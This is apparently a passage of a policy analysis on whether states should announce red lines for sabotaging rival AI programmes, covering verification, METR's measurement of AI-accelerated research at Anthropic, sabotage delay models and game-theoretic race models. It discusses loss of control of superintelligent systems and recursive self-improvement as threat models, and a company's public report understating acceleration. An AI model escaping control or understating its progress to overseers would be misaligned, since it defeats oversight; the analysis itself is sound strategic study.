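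A computing threshold has the advantage that states could agree to let outsiders check it. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a treaty under which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. Data centres would keep records that they could not secretly alter, and chips might eventually prove cryptographically how their owners had used them without revealing the details of the training.

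Daley doubts that better technology alone would settle the matter, citing a dispute from 1963 over how to verify a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but inspectors could also be spies. Both numbers were political decisions about how much doubt to tolerate, not the results of a calculation, and the treaty the two governments signed that year left out underground tests. A country that expected its lead in AI to last would have little reason to admit inspectors.

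A threshold based on dangerous capabilities is closer to what governments fear. *Superintelligence Strategy* mentions highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. But AI companies do not develop these abilities separately. A model that is better at ordinary programming will probably also be better at finding security flaws, and Abecassis notes that developers have been unable to predict how much better. The company itself could find out whether a model had crossed the threshold only by testing the finished model, and a foreign government would have to find this out from outside the company.

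#### The time left to act

Abecassis also objects to automated AI research as a threshold because it comes so late. Hendrycks has argued that a fully automated research effort would probably take months to produce superintelligence, and that foreign governments could detect and disrupt it in that time. Others think it could move too fast for anyone to respond. Either way, the forbidden activity would differ very little from permitted work such as letting AI systems write software. The same computers could do both, and a laboratory could switch between them without building anything.

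Barnett and Scher borrow the term "breakout time" from nuclear policy to describe how long a state would need to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Deterrence is stable only if rivals can detect the attempt and respond within that time. A country with AI systems that can automate research may have a very short breakout time, even with limited computing power. Barnett and Scher suggest that states might then have to delete those systems and return to weaker ones, which would be hard to verify because a copy is easy to keep.

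More transparency would make violations easier to detect, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand it. Abecassis considers this circular, because the threat is credible only if a state can already see when its rival crosses the line. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already see, such as the rival's other industries, but that would be a much more dangerous policy.

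Without inspections, governments would depend on spies. Arnold points out that they would have to watch at least a dozen American developers, some with many sites, or a group of Chinese companies that he thinks are harder to infiltrate. They would also find it hard to convince a rival that they were only monitoring its progress, since the same information would help them catch up. Barnett and Scher write that, for such spying to work, laboratories would have to be secure enough to keep out criminals but not rival governments.

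### Automated AI research in November 2026

When Hendrycks and Khoja chose automated AI research as their example, it was mostly a forecast. By November 2026, two leading companies had published measurements of their progress towards it or allowed outsiders to do so. These measurements make it possible to ask whether a foreign government could have known how far the companies had got.

#### Which measure counts

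OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) reports how often the company's AI agents finished research tasks without help. The estimated success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

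Some of this rise may come from staff learning which tasks to give the agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The article also reports that the researchers responsible for the first stage of training GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every important idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said that his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

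Suppose a rival had warned the United States in 2025 not to let AI systems take over AI research. Whether OpenAI had crossed that line would depend on the measure:

| Possible meaning of "taking over" | Had OpenAI crossed the line by November 2026? |
|---|---|
| Agents do more hours of work than people | Yes, at some point after June |
| Agents finish most tasks of two to four hours alone | Not quite |
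| Agents supply most of the important ideas | No |
| No people remain in the process | No |

*OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports OpenAI's earlier figures on how much work its agents do. In June, the agents' total effort was less than the human staff's. By September, the company was logging 3.1 working days of agent effort for every eight hours of human labour. OpenAI also announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

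A precise definition could settle which row of the table applies. Hendrycks and Khoja's wording suggests the last row, which puts OpenAI clearly below the line. But a government using that definition would have had no grounds to object while the agents' success rate doubled in seven months, and a laboratory could stay within the rule indefinitely by keeping a few people in the process.

#### What METR needed in order to see it

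Counting tasks shows how much of the work AI does, but not whether AI is speeding up progress, which matters more to a rival. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated that question at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. The company let it examine data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interview staff.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR gave a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, though Anthropic's researchers were still using their models mainly as assistants.

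Hendrycks and Khoja's threshold permits AI to assist with research and draws the line at full automation. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI fully automated it. If the pace of research can double while people are still in charge, much of what a rival fears may happen before the threshold is crossed.

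A foreign government watching from outside would probably have missed the acceleration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing had not caused it, so counting chips and data centres would not have revealed it. Testing the models on sale would not have revealed it either. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that, on the public models alone, one could still argue that the pace had hardly changed since a single jump earlier in the year. The acceleration became clear only when METR included models that Anthropic had not released.

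The company's own publications would not have been enough either. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data and found that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Spying might have given a more accurate picture, but an intelligence agency that stole only the informal polls from the company's messaging system could have raised a false alarm. In those polls, employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated their answers as very weak evidence and arrived at a figure of two for the company as a whole.

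Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it took out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to check. Daley's problem arose here even though the company had invited the inspectors and nobody was threatening to attack it.

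Doubling the speed also shortens the time left to respond after a rival crosses the line. Suppose a laboratory at the old pace would need 12 months to turn automated research into a decisive lead, and a foreign government needs 5 months to notice, confirm its suspicions and prepare a response. The government has 7 months to spare. At twice the pace, the laboratory needs 6 months, which leaves 1 month. At three times the pace, the top of METR's range, the laboratory needs 4 months, so the response comes a month too late.

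#### Observed or expected

Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration, which applies if AI is dramatically speeding up progress or if the company expects it to. After reading METR's findings, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models.

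It makes sense for a company to take safety precautions when it expects a threshold to be crossed. The precautions start earlier, and if the forecast is wrong, the company has wasted some effort. A government could enforce a red line the same way to gain time, but it would then be attacking a rival because of a forecast. The rival could not easily prove the forecast wrong, and other countries would see an attack on a laboratory that had not yet done what the line forbade.

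If the government waited for observation instead, it would need the kind of evidence that METR saw and the public did not. Even that might not be enough, since Cotra and Anthropic appear to have interpreted the same situation differently. They disagreed only about how a company had met its own policy, and two governments in a crisis would have much stronger reasons to interpret the evidence in their own favour.

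These disclosures are among the best evidence available to outsiders. They are largely voluntary, though OpenAI wants the law to require them from every laboratory. If a foreign government used them as a trigger for sabotage, companies would have a strong reason to stop publishing them or to choose measures that understate their progress. A state that wants to keep receiving this information would do better not to tie its threshold directly to a company's announcement.

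All of these measurements come from American companies, and no Chinese laboratory has published any in comparable detail. Because the American companies were also ahead, the first government with a reason to enforce a red line at automated research would probably have been China's, although MAIM was introduced to American readers with a story about a Chinese laboratory.

### What AI researchers think of red lines

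Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers, who were divided about whether red lines would help. Twenty regarded the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and almost all of the 25 favoured measures to make companies' work more transparent. The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at leading AI companies, four had left them, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profit organisations.

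Supporters and sceptics raised similar difficulties. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it relates to the abstract danger that prompted it. For example, a limit on benchmark scores is easy to check, but a model can exceed it without being dangerous. Others doubted that anyone could verify compliance without intolerable surveillance. A researcher at a leading company expected any fixed threshold to look silly in hindsight, because AI might automate some part of research without much changing as a result. In 2026, OpenAI's agents took over much of the monitoring of training runs while people continued to direct the work, which partly supports this view.

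A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule is at least hard to reinterpret under pressure, which matters a lot if two hostile governments have to rely on it.

The study found more agreement that the relevant systems would be hard to observe. Seventeen of the 25 participants expected that companies or governments would increasingly reserve models with advanced programming or research abilities for their own use. When the researchers classified the answers more narrowly, half of the 20 people with a clear view expected companies to keep such models entirely in-house, and a fifth expected public release. Anthropic's unreleased models are consistent with the majority's expectation.

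Field and colleagues invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may have been unusually interested in the subject. Ten of them came through personal contacts and recommendations. The researchers do not claim that their sample represents the field. They defined a red line as a limit that should trigger a big response from developers or governments, and most of the discussion concerned regulation. A researcher who opposes a fixed legal limit might still want governments to warn each other about sabotage, or might find that idea much worse.

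### What an attack would achieve

A government that detected a crossing in time would still have to stop the programme, and MAIM's advocates and critics disagree about how much damage sabotage would do. In one quantitative model, physical attacks on American and Chinese computing delay AI programmes by roughly one to five years.

The model starts from forecasts of how much computing each country will have and how quickly software will improve. It then removes part of a country's computing and calculates how much later that country reaches a given level of AI. Destroying even 90 per cent of the existing stock has little effect, because on current trends each year's new chips add more computing than the previous year's. Cutting off the supply of new chips early causes a longer delay, but doing so matters much less once the country has installed most of what it needs. None of the simulated attacks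 in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years.

The attacked state can recover some of that time. In the model, its government takes nine tenths of the surviving computing power and gives it to the leading company, which stops serving customers and uses all its computing power for research. This nearly cancels out the effect of a fairly large attack. After a smaller one, the leading company can end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime, so the attacker may speed up the project it meant to stop.

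Several assumptions push these estimates in different directions. One is that the attacked state keeps building at the planned rate whatever happens. Private investors would probably be reluctant to pay for buildings that a foreign power had just bombed, and the delay would be longer if the government did not replace their money. On the other hand, the model takes the destruction as given, without estimating whether an attacker could carry out dozens of successful strikes against a nuclear power or what would happen next. It also covers only physical attacks on computing, so it cannot show what cyberattacks or sanctions, which are lower on MAIM's escalation ladder, would achieve. The forecasts of software progress are the most doubtful part, because even METR's estimate of the current pace is very uncertain.

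#### What a threat of delay is worth

Whether a delay would deter a rival depends largely on how far ahead the rival is. If an attack would cause a two-year delay, a rival with a one-year lead would lose the race, but a rival with a three-year lead would still win, only later.

The earlier timing example can show how much this matters. In that example, the rival still had to spend 10 on a programme that would be worth 30 when finished, and a successful attack wiped out that value and did a further 20 of damage. Suppose now that an attack only delays the programme. The finished programme is then worth 10 if the delay makes the rival lose its lead, and 27 if it doesn't.

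| Effect of a successful attack | Early: rival goes on if the chance of attack is below | Late: rival goes on if the chance of attack is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ends the programme | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Delays it and costs the rival its lead | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Delays it but leaves the rival ahead | 0.87 | No threat is enough |

A threat of delay can therefore deter a rival almost as well as a threat of destruction if the state making the threat is close behind and makes it early. If that state is far behind, the delay itself hardly matters to the rival, and nearly all the deterrence comes from the other damage the threatened action would cause.

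The example makes the deterrer look stronger than it is, because it treats the two countries as equally able to attack. A Chinese attack on American computing would be close to infeasible, according to the delay model's author. The United States has far more computing to destroy, and China has less ability to strike at a distance and still depends on imported chips that such a war would cut off. So in late 2026 China had more reason than the United States to fear the other's automated research, but less ability to stop it by force.

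A delay is useful only if the attacker can use the time. It might hope to negotiate limits or give researchers longer to make AI systems safe. The attacked state would probably spend that time moving its programme into protected sites under military control and working faster, with less patience for inspectors or safety research. The attacker would also know less about the programme after the attack, as the United States knew less about Iraq after the bombing of 1998.

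Timing enforcement is similarly difficult. An attack slows a programme most when the rival has few chips installed and its models are still unimpressive. But at that stage a government has the least evidence that the programme is dangerous and would find it hardest to justify an attack to its own public. By the time the evidence is as strong as METR's was in November 2026, much of the hardware is in place and an attack slows the programme less.

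## Strategic analysis: the dispute over announcing thresholds for AI

Since March 2025 strategists have argued about whether governments should threaten to sabotage one another's AI programmes. They usually treat announcing the threat beforehand as a secondary question, and their answers tend to depend on whether they expect sabotage to happen anyway. Those who expect it want clear, early warnings, while those who think governments could still avoid it would rather nobody made the threat.

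### Whether announcements prevent misunderstanding

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threshold can begin vague and still restrain a rival, provided governments keep discussing how they would respond to particular developments. They write that American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and that no rival has tried to find out exactly how destructive it would have to be. They also note that the law constantly relies on undefined words such as "reasonable", and they consider tax law, which mostly avoids such words, especially fragile.

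As before, the absence of an attack is weak evidence that the threat worked. The legal comparison also omits the role of courts. When two drivers disagree about what was reasonable, a court decides, and its rulings gradually clarify what the word means. No court will do this for AI, so governments would have to do it through talks. The comparison therefore supports a vague threshold only if those talks take place.

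If states don't announce their thresholds, Hendrycks and Khoja rely on early sabotage to signal them. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* sets out the arguments on both sides, including a similar argument that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and minor sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate before anything worse. Delaney also notes that nobody has told Russia exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its jets, and that this uncertainty probably makes Russia more careful. But a Russian pilot at least knows where the border is, whereas the players in RAND's war games struggled to work out what was happening to them and who was responsible.

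The deterring state can also misread how a rival responds to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think that if the rival hardens its programme and refuses to negotiate, other states will have ample proof of its belligerent intentions. Suppose half of all rivals want dominance and half only want to protect what they have. If 90 per cent of the first group and 70 per cent of the second would harden after sabotage, seeing a rival harden raises the chance that it wants dominance only from 50 to 56 per cent.

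Hendrycks and Khoja make a better argument that a threshold can be useful even when it fails to stop a race. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND had objected that a rival gains nothing by giving in, since it loses its programme whether it halts the work or has it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state can attach its threat to an especially dangerous method, such as automated AI research. A rival determined to compete could then choose a safer method and keep the rest of its programme. This gives the rival a reason to comply, which is a good argument for naming the forbidden step instead of threatening the whole programme.

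The RAND researchers' larger worry was that nobody would know when the moment of danger had come. Each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, which could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeated in 2026. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is true of any race to superintelligence, because poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards hasty attacks with or without MAIM. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' best models.

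They are right that the fear would exist without the policy. But a sabotage policy also creates units trained to carry it out and leaders who have promised to use them, and it sets out for nervous officials which signs of progress call for an attack. These could turn fear into an attack that would not otherwise have happened.

Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* about where the danger lies. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, attributes it to uncertainty, because in the years before AGI arrives governments will not know what their rivals can do, what they intend or where they draw their red lines. She compares this with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that faster development could be safer, as long as governments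 can follow one another's progress through test results and the scale of computing. Advanced AI might then help them forecast how a rival would interpret a move.

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same volume that speed is itself the danger because it tempts companies and governments to cut corners on safety. It could also change the strategic situation within weeks, whereas the superpowers had years to work out the ideas that steadied the Cold War. Kreps put full AGI 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people.

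Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's timetable, and it has not brought the openness Kreps hoped for, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show. Faster progress makes such information more valuable to a rival. Kreps's point about red lines still holds, because a government can tell a rival what it would not tolerate without revealing anything about its own laboratories.

### Whether a rival would believe the threat

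A clear threat can still be unbelievable if the target can threaten something worse in return. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, make this their main objection to MAIM's credibility. A Chinese cyberattack on an American laboratory might provoke the nuclear response the United States hinted at in 2018, and a missile strike would be more dangerous still. China's leaders might decide they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

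The earlier example of a surprise attack shows how much retaliation matters. In that example, stopping the programme was worth 100 to the deterrer, and attacking reduced its payoff by 25. Suppose the rival could retaliate and inflict a loss of 300. Even an attack certain to succeed would then be worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation were below 25 per cent. If hardening halved the attack's chance of success, that limit would fall to about 8 per cent.

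Wildeford and Delaney therefore describe an alternative in which the United States commits in advance to massive retaliation for sabotage, hardens its AI programme and makes the programme's progress hard for outsiders to judge. They call this risky, but do not think it obviously riskier than a regime of sabotage without agreed red lines. It would also leave open the possibility that the United States wins the race.

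This alternative is also an announced threshold, set by the state that owns the data centres. Mueller, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, sees the usual trade-off in wording it, because wording that makes the threat credible also lets an opponent act just short of the threshold. Nuclear weapons probably discourage large strikes on American or Chinese data centres. But nobody would expect a nuclear response below some level of damage, and an attacker could not be sure what that level was.

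Retaliating in kind would not deter much either. A state behind in the race might be glad to lose its own AI programme if the leader lost a better one, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. He also notes that defences deter an attacker only when trying is expensive. If sabotage is cheap, a state may attempt it even with a poor chance of success. Wildeford and Delaney's alternative would thus work better against missiles than against malicious code, and it would push rivals towards covert attacks, which are the hardest to interpret.

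The two kinds of announcement would be dangerous together. Suppose Beijing publicly promises to disable any laboratory that automates its research, and Washington publicly promises severe retaliation for any sabotage. If an American laboratory crossed Beijing's line, either one leader would have to break a public promise or both countries would take the first steps towards war. If both had kept quiet, either could have chosen not to act. Wildeford and Delaney point out that even negotiating under a Chinese threat could look like giving in to blackmail, so an American president might refuse a settlement that served American interests.

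A defender of MAIM replied in a comment beneath their essay that the danger comes from the gap between two countries' AI, and that stealing the leader's model is arguably sabotage because it narrows that gap. Theft is far less likely than a missile to start a war. It also works best without a warning, because a warning would prompt the laboratory to improve its security.

Delaney has put numbers on the dispute, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will use sabotage to delay the American programme by at least six months. If that happens, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down to avoid a world war. The chance of all three happening is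 therefore about 25 per cent.

Announcements would mainly affect the last two estimates. If a clear Chinese warning made the United States 80 per cent likely to back down, the total would rise to about 34 per cent. If an American promise of retaliation halved the chance of Chinese sabotage, the total would fall to about 13 per cent. However, Delaney's scheme is not well suited to judging announcements, because its second step requires an attack that delays the programme, and an ideal warning would make the attack unnecessary. He does note that if the United States expected both sabotage and its own retreat, it might do best not to race at all.

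### Threats attached to an agreed rule

A threat may be easier to accept if it enforces a rule that both sides have adopted. Brundage proposes common standards for keeping people in control of AI, protecting the most capable models from theft, and preventing AI from helping people make biological and similar weapons. Independent inspectors would check compliance. Penalties would start with losing access to advanced chips and rise through tariffs and embargoes to military action by a coalition in extreme cases. Each penalty would have a clearly specified trigger.

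Brundage concedes that this may look close to the pre-emptive attack he wants to avoid. He argues that it differs because the target would have broken a defined standard, whereas a pre-emptive attack is likely partly because no standard exists. A standard would make compliance less humiliating, since a Chinese leader could close a laboratory because it had broken an international rule, rather than because Washington had demanded it. But the penalties would fall unequally, because American companies and their partners supply most of the best chips. China might regard the standards as, in effect, an American red line.

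Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing with Kreps and colleagues, doubt that conventional arms control can work for AI. Civilian and military uses are so alike that inspectors would need access to a country's industrial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to carry recognisable markers or use distinct hardware. That might help states count one another's AI weapons, but it would do much less to enforce MAIM's proposed threshold, because a company can automate its research without building anything military.

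MIRI has gone further than Brundage by drafting a treaty that provides for protective action against dangerous AI development. Governments that signed it would have received the warning early and agreed to it, but a government that refused to sign could read the same clause as an ultimatum. The treaty would therefore solve the timing problem only for states willing to join, and a state seeking dominance would be the least likely to do so.

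### Whether there is enough reason to attack

All these threats assume that a rival's lead in AI could be intolerable. James Fearon, whose models shaped the theory of threats, argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that such a lead would probably be tolerable, because AI is very unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To do that, a state would need to destroy almost all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop almost all of those fired in return. Either would require thousands of uncertain steps to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse. The enemy could use decoys, disconnect its nuclear controls from outside networks, or hide submarines in large lakes. If missile defence became nearly perfect, the enemy could smuggle bombs in instead.

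Fearon uses North Korea to show how little wealth and technology matter against a nuclear state. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He compares past wars between great powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers, he says, is more like an auction, because the side that cares more can keep raising the risk of nuclear war, however badly its army is doing.

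If Fearon is right, the motive for a preventive war over AI largely disappears. The motive for sabotage is harder to remove because, on Powell's reasoning, even a small shift in power can justify an attack that destroys little. A lead in AI that could never threaten China's survival might still help the United States in a war over Taiwan, and China might think a quiet cyberattack worthwhile to reduce that lead.

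Fearon also leaves out one of MAIM's two motives, saying he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. Nuclear submarines would not reassure a government that expected its rival to lose control of a superintelligent system. Even on the question of dominance, Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A president who wrongly thought that a rival was about to escape nuclear deterrence could still order an attack. Mueller therefore advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for it, though he admits that companies seeking investment have a strong incentive to do so.

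Mazarr reaches a similar conclusion to Fearon's for different reasons. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields. Turning even a brilliant system's ideas into an advantage would still take time, because it would require laboratory tests, factories and armies. If no single moment offers one country absolute power, an attack is never justified. He therefore proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, and that the United States make this an official doctrine.

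He would support the pledge with better intelligence on foreign AI, continued investment to avoid falling far behind, and above all resilience, which means dispersing and defending data centres and preparing society to withstand attacks that use AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also prefer resilience, and would develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim to avoid disaster whatever course the race takes, rather than to win or slow it.

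The acceleration that METR measured supports part of Mazarr's forecast, because it came without an obvious leap. But a faster pace makes any given delay more serious. If the pace of progress doubles, a country six months behind is as far behind as it would have been with a one-year delay at the old pace. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney likewise argued that a small gap in time could become a large gap in capability if AI began to improve itself.

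Resilience also conflicts with MAIM, which depends on data centres staying vulnerable. Mazarr argues that a well-protected data centre calms a crisis because nobody is tempted to attack it. But a government that drew a red line for its rival while hardening its own programme would seem to want a veto over the other side without granting one in return. Mueller describes the general problem: a state cannot fully protect itself and also reassure others by staying vulnerable.

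### Whether anyone would believe the promises

The dispute involves several promises. A state practising MAIM promises not to sabotage a rival that stays below the threshold. Mazarr wants states to promise not to attack AI programmes at all. In a third promise, the leading state commits not to use superior AI to destroy its rivals. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine this last promise from the American side. They object that Hendrycks and Khoja assume states cannot trust one another with superintelligence, but do not consider whether the leader might deliberately earn that trust.

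Mazarr's pledge would be easy to keep while neither country feared defeat, but a country that believed the other was months from an unbeatable lead might see breaking its promise as a minor matter. Mazarr accepts that pledges alone would not be strong enough, given how little the two governments trust each other. He sees pledges as a base for further measures.

The leading state's promise has the opposite weakness, because the state would break it after winning. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties. Today's penalties could become trivial, since a state that dominated the world would have little to fear from foreign anger or lost trade. And even sincere leaders may leave office, or change their minds once they have that power.

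These difficulties rule out some of the usual ways to make a promise believable. A state can show resolve, but not restraint, by spending money on its forces. Suppose avoiding a preventive attack is worth 60 to a restrained United States and 100 to an aggressive one that plans to crush its rivals later. The aggressive government would pay any sum the restrained one would pay to prove its good intentions, so China would learn nothing from the payment. Public promises are a little better, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking one if the country gained from it.

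They see more promise in costs that the leader could recover by behaving well. The United States might place valuable assets in escrow, to be forfeited if it attacked another country's sovereignty. Nobody has tried anything like this, and the assets would have to be worth more to it than world domination. AI that refused to help overthrow foreign governments would be a still stronger guarantee. American developers could write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how they want their systems to behave. But nobody can yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and China would also need to know that the United States had no other models hidden.

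A promise may not need to be that strong, however, because China would be uncertain about much else. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can give one country complete dominance, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would use that dominance to destroy the Chinese state. The overall danger is 15 per cent. If China would risk a preventive attack only when the danger was above 10 per cent, the United States would only need to lower the last figure to 30 per cent, which would reduce the overall danger to 9 per cent. Patell and Guest make this argument in general terms. They add that a promise only needs to last until the rival expects to catch up.

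Such a promise could complement a threshold. The state that is behind would say what it could not tolerate, and the leader would say what it would never do with its lead. Each would have less reason to fear the other's announcement, although both would still face the problem of proof.

### What the formal models test

Game theorists have begun to model the race, and their models offer some check on these arguments. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, June 2026) sets out a series of games between the United States and China. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the economist David Tan, models the decision to deploy AGI. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when pausing would be in a state's own interest.

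| Model | Players and choices | Payoffs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND (Root) | The United States and China cooperate or sabotage | Growth is highest if both cooperate | Both sabotage |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two identical states deploy AGI or wait | The first to deploy takes most of the prize; both suffer any catastrophe | They deploy even at an expected loss |
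| Roussel and colleagues | A leader and a laggard race or pause | A safe win is worth 1; a safe loss is worth less; a catastrophe may cost far more than 1 | Both may pause if they fear a catastrophe enough |

Root's first game is a prisoner's dilemma. In an example with invented payoffs, each country gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country gains 1 by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 1 each instead of the 3 they would have got by cooperating.

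An announcement would change nothing in this game. A threat to sabotage a rival that crosses a line is pointless if the rival expects sabotage anyway, and neither country would believe the other's promise to refrain. A threshold can work only if the deterrer has no wish to attack a rival that has stopped, as in the earlier timing example. If Root's basic game better describes the AI race, thresholds will fail, however credible the threat, because neither country will believe the other's assurance of restraint.

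Root then adds AI-enabled "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and finds that each makes matters worse. The result for repeated play is surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate by letting them punish one another later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes accumulating dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

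Tan's model casts doubt on even that hope. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the chance that it stays under control, *D* the loss that a catastrophe would inflict on each state, and *I* the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the state that deploys first expects

π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

while the state that waits expects −(1 − π)*D*. Both bear the same risk of catastrophe, so it cancels out when a state compares the two. The state prefers to deploy first whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however terrible *D* may be.

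Suppose π is 0.8, *D* is 100 and *I* is 10. Deployment is worth its risks only if *V* is above 37.5, but each state will rush to deploy first once *V* passes 12.5. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and 37.5 the suicide region. If *V* is 30, for example, the first state to deploy expects to lose 6 and the second expects to lose 20, so both would rather be first. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, the top of the region would rise to 62.5 and the bottom would stay at 12.5.

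A believable threat of sabotage could narrow this region, although Tan does not include one. Suppose a state that deployed had a one-in-two chance of an attack that caused it a further loss of 40. Its rival would not share the expected loss of 20, so that loss would not cancel out. The state would then wait until *V* reached 37.5, the point at which deployment would be worth its risks without the threat. Tan proposes financial penalties that would work in the same way, and also sharing the prize. Sharing could achieve more than this particular threat. In this example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the benefits would stop both states from deploying until *V* reached 62.5, where their combined gains would cover their combined risks.

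The cancellation depends on each state believing that the other will deploy if it waits. Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which two states decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first. This is another reason to communicate early, while each government still thinks the other might stop.

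Roussel and colleagues also find that restraint is possible. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. In a simplified version with two equally capable states, a state racing alone is sure to finish first, and if both pause, each has an even chance of eventually winning. If winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a catastrophe −*C*, racing alone is worth 0.85 − 0.15*C* and pausing together is worth 0.5. Each state would therefore honour a joint pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be at least about 2.3 times as bad as winning would be good. If the loser still received 0.3, a joint pause would be worth 0.65 and the figure would fall to about 1.3.

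Above that figure, each state would rather pause if the other does, but neither wants to pause alone. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Trust. An announcement could help most here, by convincing each state that the other would hold back. It could help less in their other three situations, where both states race regardless, both pause regardless, or the leader pauses while the laggard tries to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the world is moving towards restraint because people increasingly fear losing control of AI, but their evidence is largely open letters and opinion polls, which do not show how governments weigh that fear against the prospect of defeat.

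Two of the models complicate Kreps's view that clarity is stabilising. Roussel and colleagues find that states race more readily when they are sure what it would take to build superintelligence. Moderate doubt makes a pause sensible in a wider range of conditions, because neither side is confident of winning. In Tan's model, reliable monitoring calms the race while both states are far from the goal, but later it could prompt a lagging state to rush out an unsafe system once it saw that its rival was nearly ready. A threshold backed by good monitoring might therefore hold for years but fail near the end of the race, when it was most needed.

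None of this work tests announcements directly. States in Tan's model can only deploy or wait, those in Roussel and colleagues' model can only race or pause, and Root's list of features does not include announcements. The older models of Fearon, Trager and Slantchev include threats and demands, but not an AI race in which a small lead might suddenly grow. A model that combined the two would come much closer to the decision governments face.

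### The premises on which they differ

These strategists disagree more about how governments would behave than about how to word a threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja would use talks to make a vague threshold more precise, and Brundage would specify triggers once states had agreed on standards.

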